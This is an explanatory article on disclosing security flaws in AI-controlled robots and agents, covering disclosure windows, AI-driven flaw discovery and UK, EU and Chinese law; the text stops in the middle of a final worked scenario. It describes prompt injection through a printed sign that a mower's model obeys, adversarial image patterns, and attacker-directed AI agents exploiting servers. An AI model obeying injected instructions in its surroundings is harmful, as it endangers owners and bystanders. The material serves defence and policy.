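# Vulnerability disclosure for AI agents that control physical equipment

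## What is vulnerability disclosure, and what can go wrong in a machine run by AI?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about a security flaw in a product, usually the maker first and the public later. A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate its security policy, the written or unwritten rules about who may do what with it. A robot mower that takes driving commands from any phone within range has a vulnerability, because its owner never meant to let strangers steer it. Custom largely governs whom the finder of a flaw tells, how long they wait and how much detail they reveal. These customs developed around software for ordinary computers and later spread to connected consumer devices.

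Vulnerability disclosure now also has to work for AI-run machines, meaning physical equipment in which a trained model chooses at least some of the actions. Home robots, industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars can all fall into this group. So can household equipment controlled by a software agent that has no body of its own but can switch on the heating or the lights.

Some of this equipment is already common. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots in operation that year. Both totals include every kind of robot, and many factory robots only repeat programmed movements, so trained models run fewer robots than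 these totals.

Self-driving cars are far fewer, but they carry passengers on public roads. Waymo had 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ lead the market for household agents, according to Roepel (2026, *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*). Amazon has also been expanding what Alexa+ can operate, with new tools that let smart-home brands connect more of their devices' features to it, as Mehrotra reported in July (2026, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*).

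### From private report to public advisory

A coordinator is a neutral body that passes reports between finders and makers. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the life of a report into stages, and an invented case shows how they follow one another.

Suppose a researcher buys a robot mower and discovers that it obeys Bluetooth commands from any phone nearby. The researcher writes down the model, the software version, the steps that reproduce the fault and what a stranger could do with it, then sends this report privately to the maker. If the maker has no address for such reports, or never answers, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. Coordinators also help when several makers use the same faulty part, or when the researcher and the maker disagree.

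The maker's engineers then try to reproduce the fault. They can't do so for some reports because essential information is missing, and others describe a problem the maker already knows about. The engineers also have other work, so the maker has to rank each valid report against it.

Before publication the flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public serial number for a known vulnerability in a product. A numbering authority, often the product's maker, assigns identifiers within a stated scope. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains why the identifier matters in practice. When US government security rules call for patching all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. Commercial scanning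 tools also use the identifiers, looking up those that apply to the product version they detect. A flaw without an identifier can therefore be real and public but missing from the lists that administrators work through.

Meanwhile the maker writes and tests a fix, and the researcher may confirm that it works. The next step is an advisory, a public notice that typically covers the affected versions, the danger and what owners should do. The researcher, the maker and the coordinator may each publish one.

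The guide adds deployment as one more stage after publication. A mower that has spent the winter unplugged in a shed remains vulnerable after the advisory appears, until someone connects it and installs the update.

The disclosure window is the time between the private report and the planned publication, and its usual length has long been disputed. During an embargo, those who know of the flaw agree to keep it private. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join the embargo and the longer it lasts.

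### Secrecy, full disclosure and the middle course

Another option for the finder of the mower flaw was full disclosure, which means publishing every detail at once without telling the maker first. Owners can then protect themselves immediately, for instance by switching the machine off, and the maker faces public pressure to act. But attackers also get the details before a repair exists.

The opposite course is permanent secrecy, in which the finder or the maker never publishes the flaw. Attackers can't learn of it from an announcement, but they may find it on their own. Meanwhile, nobody tells owners that they have a reason to install an update or stop using the product.

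Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, give evidence that secrecy no longer protects robots as well as it seemed to when few people knew how to take one apart. They gave an AI security tool the product names of three consumer robots (a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a window cleaner) and let it look for weaknesses under human supervision. In about seven hours, the tool helped them identify 38 vulnerabilities. They estimate that experts working in the traditional way would have needed 33 hours. Neither time comes from a controlled measurement, and some of the researchers work for the company that built the tool, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. But even 33 hours is less than a working week, so secrecy is unlikely to protect a robot for as long as the product lasts.

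Coordinated disclosure lies between these two courses. The finder tells the maker or a coordinator first, and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Many finders add a patch-or-publish rule, under which they publish the details when the period ends, whether or not a fix exists. This keeps a slow maker from delaying publication indefinitely. In its guide, CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one with incomplete and contradictory requirements, and says that no formula minimises the harm in every case.

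Coordinated disclosure took decades to become the norm. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). During the 1990s many researchers preferred full disclosure, posting their findings on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often because makers had ignored private reports. The first CVE identifiers, issued in 1999, gave everyone a common way to refer to the same flaw. By the time CERT/CC published its full guide in 2017, a process convened by a US Commerce Department agency had produced its own guide and the Justice Department had issued legal guidelines for companies setting up a reporting programme, as CyberScoop noted at the time.

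### The layers of a household robot

A household robot runs software from several companies, and any of it can have a flaw. The lowest layer consists of the motor controllers and their firmware, the software stored on a device that runs its hardware. A typical flaw is a controller that accepts new firmware without checking where it came from. Makers can prevent this with a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only they can produce. The exoskeleton in the 2026 tests relied instead on a checksum, which catches accidental copying errors but not deliberate forgery. An attacker who replaces the firmware can bypass the safeguards in the layers above.

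The robot's main computer runs services such as mapping, navigation and maintenance. Developers often use a debugging service to inspect a machine while they build it. On the lawnmower, this service was still open in the finished product and gave full control of the computer without a password.

Radio links connect the robot to a phone or to the home network. Both the exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range, without the pairing step in which two devices establish trust. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a stranger up to about 70 metres away could switch off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass. (The distance comes from a datasheet for the radio module.)

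Anyone can download the phone app and take it apart, so any password or key the maker hides inside is in effect public. The window cleaner's app contained credentials for the maker's cloud platform.

The maker's cloud consists of the servers that relay commands, store data and often deliver updates. A flaw there can affect every machine at once. All the lawnmowers shared one set of login details, and the server that passed messages to them still had its default administrator password. Through that server, the testers could see 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

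None of these flaws depends on AI. The security firm IOActive found open network services and unsigned firmware in robots as early as 2017, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), written by a researcher who took part in the tests.

The upper two layers are newer. A trained model receives camera images and instructions and decides what the robot should do. In some designs the model, called a vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions directly into movements. A model flaw is a weakness in the model's learned behaviour, not an error in the code around it. One such flaw lets a specially designed pattern on an object make the model misjudge what the camera shows. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such errors can grow in a moving machine. A wrong movement changes the camera's next view, which can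 lead to another wrong movement.

The maker gives the model written instructions that set out its job and limits, and adds filters that check its inputs and outputs. A filter that inspects only the model's words can miss cases where the model refuses a dangerous request in text but the robot still acts unsafely. Conversely, according to Liu and colleagues, many attacks that succeed on the text fail on the robot, because a collision limit stops the robot or it lacks the skill to carry out the plan.

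The person who can repair a flaw, and the way the repair reaches the machine, depend on the layer:

| Layer | Who can repair it | How the repair reaches the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Motor controllers and firmware | Robot maker, sometimes with the controller's supplier | Firmware update, by radio or cable; a workshop visit or recall if the hardware cannot take one |
| Onboard services | Robot maker | Software update for the main computer |
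| Radio links | Robot maker, or the chip supplier if the flaw is in the chip's own software | Firmware update, often with a matching app update |
| Phone app | App developer, usually the robot maker | App store update, plus new credentials if the old app exposed them |
| Maker's cloud | Robot maker or the cloud platform it rents | Change on the server; the owner installs nothing |
| Model that chooses actions | Company that trained the model, or a robot maker that has retrained it | New model file on the robot, or a replacement on the server |
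| Instructions and filters | Whoever wrote them, usually the robot maker | Edit on the server, or a software update |

Many repairs require changes to more than one part of the system. If a key leaks from the phone app, the maker has to release a new version of the app and also cancel the key on the server, because old copies of the app still contain it. If the robots carry the same key, they need an update before the maker cancels it, or they will lose their connection.

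### What "the AI was hacked" can mean

Suppose the mower drives through an open garden gate into the road, and a newspaper reports that someone has hacked its AI. An attacker may have stolen a key to the maker's cloud and sent the mower a drive command. That attack doesn't involve the model and would work just as well on a mower without one.

Another possibility is a printed sign beside the gate with an instruction to carry on. The camera and text recognition work correctly, but the model treats the words on the sign as though the owner had spoken them. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text or images in its input as instructions. It can happen without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

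Liu and colleagues sort attacks on AI-run machines by where the attacker first gets in, and they list twelve such entry points. They class the sign under physical surroundings and the stolen key under networks and outside services, even though both attacks end with a mower in the road. They also separate security from safety. If the model misclassifies the road as a lawn with no attacker involved, that is a dangerous failure, but nobody has exploited a vulnerability.

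The distinction decides where a report should go, because replacing a stolen key and retraining the model to handle the sign are separate fixes, and neither solves the other problem. If a finder reports only that the mower can be made to leave the garden, the maker must first work out whether the cause is the key or the model.

The number of academic studies on each of these causes is a poor guide to which is more likely. Of the 58 attack studies in the survey, 29 involve what the machine perceives through its cameras and other sensors, while networks and connecting software are among the little-studied areas. Yet the failures in the three consumer robots involved networks, cloud servers and missing passwords. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers reflects researchers' interest, not how often real attacks happen.

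### Fixes and mitigations

A fix removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Spring and colleagues write that a fix usually means applying a patch that removes the vulnerable code or retiring the vulnerable system. Their examples of mitigation are dividing a network into separate parts, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach another, and filtering the traffic or input that reaches the system.

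For the mower that accepts commands from any nearby phone, new firmware that requires pairing is a fix, while advice to turn off Bluetooth is a mitigation that protects only the owners who follow it. A mitigation can still be the better choice for a while, since owners can turn off Bluetooth today and the maker may need months to produce the firmware.

The line between a fix and a mitigation is harder to draw for the sign by the gate. A filter that searches camera images for suspicious commands is a mitigation, because the model will still follow any sign that the filter misses. Liu and colleagues doubt that such filters can solve the problem, because a sentence that should not override the owner's instructions can be harmless in itself. Retraining changes the model itself, but it may only lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack works. Engineers can delete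 the lines of code that let a stranger's phone connect and test the result, but there are no such lines to delete for a model's tendency to follow signs. People in the field still disagree about whether that tendency counts as a vulnerability.

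## How long do researchers wait before publishing a flaw, and why?

Most organisations that report flaws in large numbers announce beforehand how long they will wait before publishing. As of December 2026, the fixed windows range from 45 to 120 days. Google and Anthropic have announced that they will cut theirs to as little as 30 days, because attackers now use AI to find flaws too. These are private policies, and any legal duty to notify the authorities applies separately.

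### The main disclosure windows

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not the maker has a fix. It announced this rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains the rule almost word for word. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. When a maker doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn other companies whose products contain the faulty part, sends the maker a reminder and then publishes (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*).

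Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, has changed its rules more often. Under its *90+30 policy*, which began in 2021, a maker had 90 days to release a patch. If the maker met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give owners time to install the patch. For instance, if a maker released a patch on day 47, the team published on day 77. A maker that missed the deadline did not get the extra 30 days, but one that could finish within 14 more days might receive a grace period.

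In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notices. About a week after each private report, it would publish the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The notices are mainly for companies that build on someone else's component. For example, a robot maker that buys its chips from a supplier could learn that a fix to the chip's software may be coming and set aside time to include it.

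In November 2026, Project Zero dropped both its grace period and the extra 30 days it had given users to install a patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw had been fixed. The window falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If a maker releases a patch on day 83, its customers now have 7 days to install it before the flaw is published, instead of 30.

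The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys reports of flaws from independent researchers and passes them on to makers. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, a maker that responds gets 120 days to fix the flaw. If the maker has neither a fix nor a reasonable explanation by then, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to mitigate the flaw. It also plans to publish a summary of its exchanges with makers that can't or won't repair a flaw.

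OpenAI and Anthropic need policies of this kind because their models find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI commits to no timetable and normally publishes only with the maker's consent. According to *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), this is because the company expects its models to find more complex flaws, which may take longer to repair properly. Anthropic, by contrast, is shortening its wait, which is currently 90 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's detailed terms are in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

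The policies also differ in how they treat urgent cases, silent makers and late repairs:

| Finder or coordinator | Window | Attackers already use the flaw | Maker doesn't respond | Fix is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to publish sooner | Warns affected companies where it can, then publishes | Publishes, unless it has negotiated another date |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | Publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline |
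| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 30 days for a critical flaw that an earlier patch failed to fix | May publish 15 business days after first contact | Publishes a limited advisory; rarely grants more time |
| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | May publish or tell a coordinator | May publish if the maker has not been diligent |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 7 days, with 7 more if the maker is working on a fix | Aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May add 14 days if the maker is making progress |

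The deadlines differ in what the organisations publish as well as in length. ZDI publishes a limited advisory after its 120-day deadline, while Project Zero publishes the technical details after its 90-day deadline.

### The case for publishing without a fix

Supporters of patch-or-publish argue that makers put off repairs when delay has no consequences for them. Childs (2023), in *Adventures in Disclosure*, sums up ZDI's view as "disclosure drives action". ZDI's history supports this argument. According to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*, before ZDI set any deadline, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed, some after three years.

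A fixed deadline doesn't allow for the good reasons a maker can have for being slow. In January 2015 Google published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, and a senior Microsoft security manager publicly criticised it for doing so, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Waiting two more days would have added little risk for owners. Haste can also produce a patch that doesn't work, a problem common enough that the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has separate deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 days for flaws that survive a first repair.

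The makers that Project Zero consulted in 2026 objected that engineers would repair the flaws with a public deadline first, even if other people had reported more dangerous ones. Silvanovich writes that they also worried that a maker unable to meet a very short deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening its window in steps partly for these reasons.

Another argument for publication is that attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy hides it only from the owners. CERT/CC points out that people routinely discover and publish flaws before makers have a fair chance to fix them. But publication also gives the details to people who would never have found them, and a flaw is more dangerous when thousands of attackers know about it than when one does. Even CERT/CC, which publishes without waiting for a fix, says that "gratuitously announcing vulnerabilities" may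 not serve public safety when there is no evidence of exploitation.

Owners also need to know about a flaw to protect themselves. The owner of the robot mower that accepts commands from any nearby phone could then turn off its Bluetooth or leave it in the shed. Announcements still matter once a fix exists. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reproduces the guide's warning that far fewer people install a fix released without an announcement than one the maker describes clearly.

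Many owners of household machines never read advisories, and some can do nothing except stop using the product. Those who do read them rarely need the details that would let someone reproduce the attack. Owners' needs are therefore a better reason to publish a warning than to publish everything. The case for threatening full publication has to rest mainly on how the threat affects makers.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

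*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure raised the chance that a maker would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

That is a large effect. If each maker had a 1% chance per day of releasing its patch while the flaw was secret, half would have a patch out after about ten weeks. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have one out after about four weeks. But the study measured the effect of publication itself, and a deadline is meant to prompt a patch before then, through the threat of publication.

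*Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) found strong evidence that the Zero Day Initiative's (ZDI) original limit of 182 days sped up the creation of patches, and indirect evidence that windows of 45 and 60 days might be impractical. ZDI later cut its limit to 120 days and reports that this reduced the time makers took overall. Project Zero (2019) reports that one software company responded 40% faster when the team compared reports on the same product over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

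The results from ZDI and Project Zero deserve less weight than those of Arora and colleagues, because both organisations are defending their own policies and a company may have become faster at repairs over seven years for reasons unrelated to Google. But all the evidence is consistent, and it's reasonable to conclude that a deadline of some months gets software repaired sooner than no deadline. That doesn't mean 30 days works better than 90. CERT/CC considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

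A recent case shows how tight a 30-day deadline can be. The security company Wiz used AI models to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and reported them on 24 August 2026. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released the patches on 21 October. The process took 58 days, just inside a 60-day window. Under a 30-day rule, Wiz would have published two days after the acknowledgement and four weeks before the patches were released. A stricter deadline might have prompted the team to respond sooner, since almost half the time passed before it acknowledged the reports.

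Makers also have to believe that the finder will keep to its own deadline. Earlier in 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had unpublished reports of serious flaws past their deadline, and gave the makers of the affected products another 30 days. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

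### How likely is it that attackers already know?

The value of secrecy depends on how soon an attacker finds the same flaw independently. If this happens at a constant rate r per day, the chance that at least one attacker has found the flaw after t days is 1 − exp(−rt).

In a worked example based on the mower, the maker releases new firmware on day 60, and on each later day 2% of the mowers still without it install it. The table compares a flaw that attackers find slowly, at 0.2% a day, with one that they find ten times as fast. The "head start" is the average time an attacker knows of the flaw before publication, counted as zero when no attacker finds it. It equals t − (1 − exp(−rt))/r, where t is the day of publication and r is the daily rate at which attackers find the flaw. All the inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

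| Day of publication | Chance attackers have it, at 0.2% a day | Chance attackers have it, at 2% a day | Average head start, at 0.2% | Average head start, at 2% | Mowers without the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 45% | 1 day | 7 days | 100% |
| 45 | 9% | 59% | 2 days | 15 days | 100% |
| 90 | 16% | 83% | 8 days | 48 days | 55% |
| 120 | 21% | 91% | 13 days | 75 days | 30% |

At the slow rate, waiting longer to publish is worthwhile. Moving publication from day 45 to day 120 gives attackers 11 more days on average, but 70% of the mowers have the new firmware by day 120. At the fast rate, the same delay gives attackers 60 more days, and in nine cases out of ten the flaw is no longer secret by day 120.

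The shortest window isn't always best, even when attackers find flaws quickly. If they have a 2% chance of finding the flaw each day, publishing on day 30 would still reveal it to them for the first time in 55% of cases, a month before the firmware fix exists. That could be worth it if owners can protect themselves by turning off Bluetooth, but if the firmware is their only protection, early publication exposes every mower to any attacker who reads the advisory.

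The model leaves out several factors. No single rate of discovery fits all flaws, because attackers may find a missing password in a day but need several years to find a subtle error in a motor controller. An attacker who finds a flaw may use it against only a few chosen targets, while publication makes it available to every attacker. The model also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the firmware release.

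### How AI has changed the timing

People are finding far more flaws because of AI. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. The maintainer of rclone, an open-source program for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention, according to comments that Willison (2026) quotes.

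Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email to another project, the data-transfer tool curl. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) expects that other people with capable AI tools would otherwise have found and reported them separately. If so, attackers could find them too. The service rated 44 of them as low severity, so the total overstates the danger, but the case suggests that several people with similar tools will often find the same flaws.

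Anthropic says that independent discoveries of the same flaw are becoming more common as models improve, and gives this as the main reason for its shorter windows. It has not published a rate. There is good reason to think that r in the mower example has risen, but there is no public measurement of how much.

Attackers use AI agents, which can evidently find some unknown flaws in minutes but can't yet break into every system they target. In September 2026 someone told a team of agents to take control of several East Asian university servers. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, recounts what Amazon learned from the attacker's records. On one server the agents found an unknown flaw in a medical imaging tool and used it to write files there, about 11 minutes after they began examining the tool. Most of the campaign failed, including some 16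 hours of work on a database at another university and attempts at more than 30,000 password combinations on a third server.

The evidence is stronger for flaws that a maker has just patched. A patch shows which part of the program changed, so an attacker can work backwards to the flaw. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found an AI system that exploits patched flaws without human help. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports posting a repair for a flaw in open-source web software for public review. Within minutes, strangers were testing the author's own website for that flaw.

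Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents only a rough idea of what the flaw was about, and they found it. The post concludes that conventional embargoes no longer give maintainers extra time. The strangers' tests came after a public repair, so they are weak evidence about reports that stay private. The experiment with the agents is more worrying for embargoes, because a hint can leak long before the details do. It is also relevant to Project Zero's early notices, which Willis defended in 2025 by arguing that they contain nothing that would materially help an attacker. A notice that names only a product reveals less than Madhavapeddy's hint did, but attackers can still learn from it which product to search for flaws.

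Google and Anthropic view the time after a patch differently. Silvanovich says it is a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption that an attack will immediately follow each patch, and argues that another month of silence only gives people a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

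For open-source software, Google has the better argument, because anyone can read the changed lines. This is less clear for a robot whose maker keeps its source code private. An attacker must first obtain the old and new firmware and compare them. That takes more work, but the tests on the three consumer robots suggest that AI tools can do much of it. When the maker changes only its own server, outsiders have no patch to study. A delay could then hide more, but it would also serve less purpose, since owners have nothing to install.

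Neither company has given up private reporting. Silvanovich accepts that embargoes still help in the short term, because immediate publication would give attackers flaws that makers cannot yet repair quickly. Silvanovich and Madhavapeddy both think embargoes protect people less than they used to, but they disagree about whether the remaining protection is worth having.

Repairs have not kept up with reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (12%), according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports may have been recent, so that share may still rise. Anthropic argues that AI also helps to write patches, and it includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can, but someone still has to review each one.

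The rclone maintainer found that the software platform GitHub now took three to four weeks to assign a CVE identifier, up from two or three days. With a 30-day disclosure window, a flaw could become public almost as soon as it had an identifier, and the scanning tools that rely on those identifiers would have little time to be updated.

### Machines that update slowly

A disclosure window is the time a maker has to produce a repair, but a machine's owner is safe only after installing that repair. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, breaks the work into stages: assessing the report, writing the patch, testing it, getting any approval that partner companies require, delivering it and activating it, sometimes with a restart. AI can speed up the assessment and the writing. It helps much less with delivery and activation when a mower is out of range of the home network, or when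 an operator will restart a factory robot only when the production line stops.

The case for a 30-day window depends on owners receiving a repair soon after the maker finishes it. Suppose the mower's maker releases repaired firmware on day 25. If 2% of the remaining vulnerable mowers install it each day, about 90% are still vulnerable when the details come out on day 30. Under the old 90+30 rule, Project Zero would have waited until day 55, when about 55% would still be vulnerable. The extra 25 days would protect owners less if attackers had already worked out the flaw from the firmware.

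The argument also holds only if the company facing the deadline can deliver the repair, and often it can't. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has finished its patch but the companies that use its component have not yet built it into their products. If the flaw is in a robot's chip, for example, the deadline puts pressure on the chip supplier, but the robot's owners have to wait for the robot maker to add the patch.

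Some makers could protect owners before the firmware fix is ready. Silvanovich urges them to prepare emergency measures other than patches, and makers are already trying one such measure, which is to disable the vulnerable feature temporarily. A maker of robot mowers could block remote driving commands at its server within hours. This would not stop commands sent directly to the mower over Bluetooth, and a small maker may never have built a way to block commands at the server.

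Existing policies allow extra time for hard cases, but the finder decides which cases qualify. Project Zero lists extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, the processor design flaws it waited 216 days to publish. Anthropic promises to agree on a timetable for software that is hard to deploy, citing critical infrastructure as an example. CERT/CC waits longer when a fix requires changes to standards or core operating system components. None of these policies mentions robots or specifies how much extra time a slow update gets, so a robot maker can ask for an extension but can't plan on getting one.

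Delaying publication further would help only the owners who will eventually install the update. If a fifth of the mowers never connect to the internet again, that fifth will be as vulnerable after a year as after a month. Their owners need a warning that includes steps they can take, such as turning off the radio, and the need is more urgent if the flaw could injure someone.

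## What does the law on connected devices require of robot makers?

British and EU laws on connected devices put duties on makers. In Britain, a maker must give finders a way to report flaws. In the EU, it must also warn the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw, and from December 2027 it will have to repair flaws and publish information about the repairs. No British or EU-wide law sets how many days a finder must wait before publishing a flaw. Chinese rules restrict what finders may publish before a fix exists, and they require makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days.

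### Rules for consumer devices

EN 303 645, which the standards body ETSI first published in 2020, is a European security standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet. A maker that follows it must publish a disclosure policy with contact details and state when a finder can expect an acknowledgement and status updates. The standard only recommends that the maker deal with reported flaws "in a timely manner". A note gives 90 days as the conventional time for software, and adds that hardware repairs and updates that have to reach devices can take longer. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

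The UK has turned part of the standard into law. Since 29 April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to publish a contact point for security reports and say when people who report a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates. They must also avoid easily guessed default passwords and publish the date until which they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period and no deadline for fixing flaws, so a maker could answer every report on time, fix none of the flaws and still comply with these rules. The law covers robot mowers but not robots sold only to factories.

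### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers factory and household robots, and it binds any maker that sells in the EU, wherever the maker is based.

Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker must have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, provide an address for reports and remedy vulnerabilities "without delay". Security updates must normally be free. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, says this support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

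The duty to report to the authorities started on 11 September 2026, before the main duties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed simplifying several digital laws, but reporting began on schedule. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* still gives December 2027 as the start of the main duties.

A maker must report two kinds of event: attackers actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting sets them out, come in stages:

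| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The 14-day deadline starts only when a repair or mitigation is ready, so it doesn't set a date by which the maker must finish the repair.

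The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally to ENISA at the same time. The team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a team may delay this step in exceptional circumstances.

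A finder's report doesn't normally start the 24-hour clock. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that the clock starts when the maker has checked the facts and is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product. Germany's cybersecurity agency adds that a published exploit isn't enough if nobody has seen attackers use it. The researchers who got into the robot mowers' cloud server were not malicious, so their test alone would not have required the maker to report to the authorities.

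The reporting duty also covers robots sold before the Act. It continues after support ends, when the maker no longer has to repair the flaw. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that makers only have to report the exploited flaws they learn about and don't have to search their old products for them.

Once a maker knows of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, it must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and explain any steps they can take to protect themselves. It can do this privately, for example by contacting the factories that own the robot. From December 2027, the maker must also publish information about a vulnerability once a security update is available. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too dangerous.

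The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its main duties. The article on fines applies only from December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty begins. Until then, regulators cannot use the Act's strongest sanction to enforce that duty.

### China's rules on reporting and publication

Many robot makers are Chinese and must also follow the *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products*, which took effect on 1 September 2021. Makers must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. They must also promptly arrange a repair and notify any users who need to act.

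Finders in China may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has provided a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the case with the maker and report it to the industry and public security ministries, which then decide whether to allow it. They also may not publish tools designed to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

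In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source component. One of the company's engineers had reported the flaw to the project's maintainers.

The four sets of rules divide the three duties differently:

| Rules | Telling the authorities | Telling users | Publishing |
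|---|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645 | No duty | Recommends telling them when they need an update | Disclosure policy |
| UK regime | No duty to report flaws | How long security updates will last | Contact point and reply times |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents, starting within 24 hours | Affected users, after exploitation or a severe incident | Repaired flaws, from December 2027 |
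| China's 2021 rules | All vulnerabilities, within two days | Users who need to act | Generally not before a fix |

A government that receives details of unrepaired flaws could use them for spying, and someone could steal them from its database. The EU rule carries this risk too, but it covers exploited flaws, which at least one attacker already knows about. The Chinese rule creates a larger risk because it also covers flaws known only to the finder and the maker.

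### A European finder and a Chinese maker

Suppose a researcher in France finds that strangers can use a maker's cloud service to drive its robot mower. The maker is Chinese and sells the mower in both China and Europe. The researcher reports the flaw privately and will publish it if the maker hasn't patched it within 90 days.

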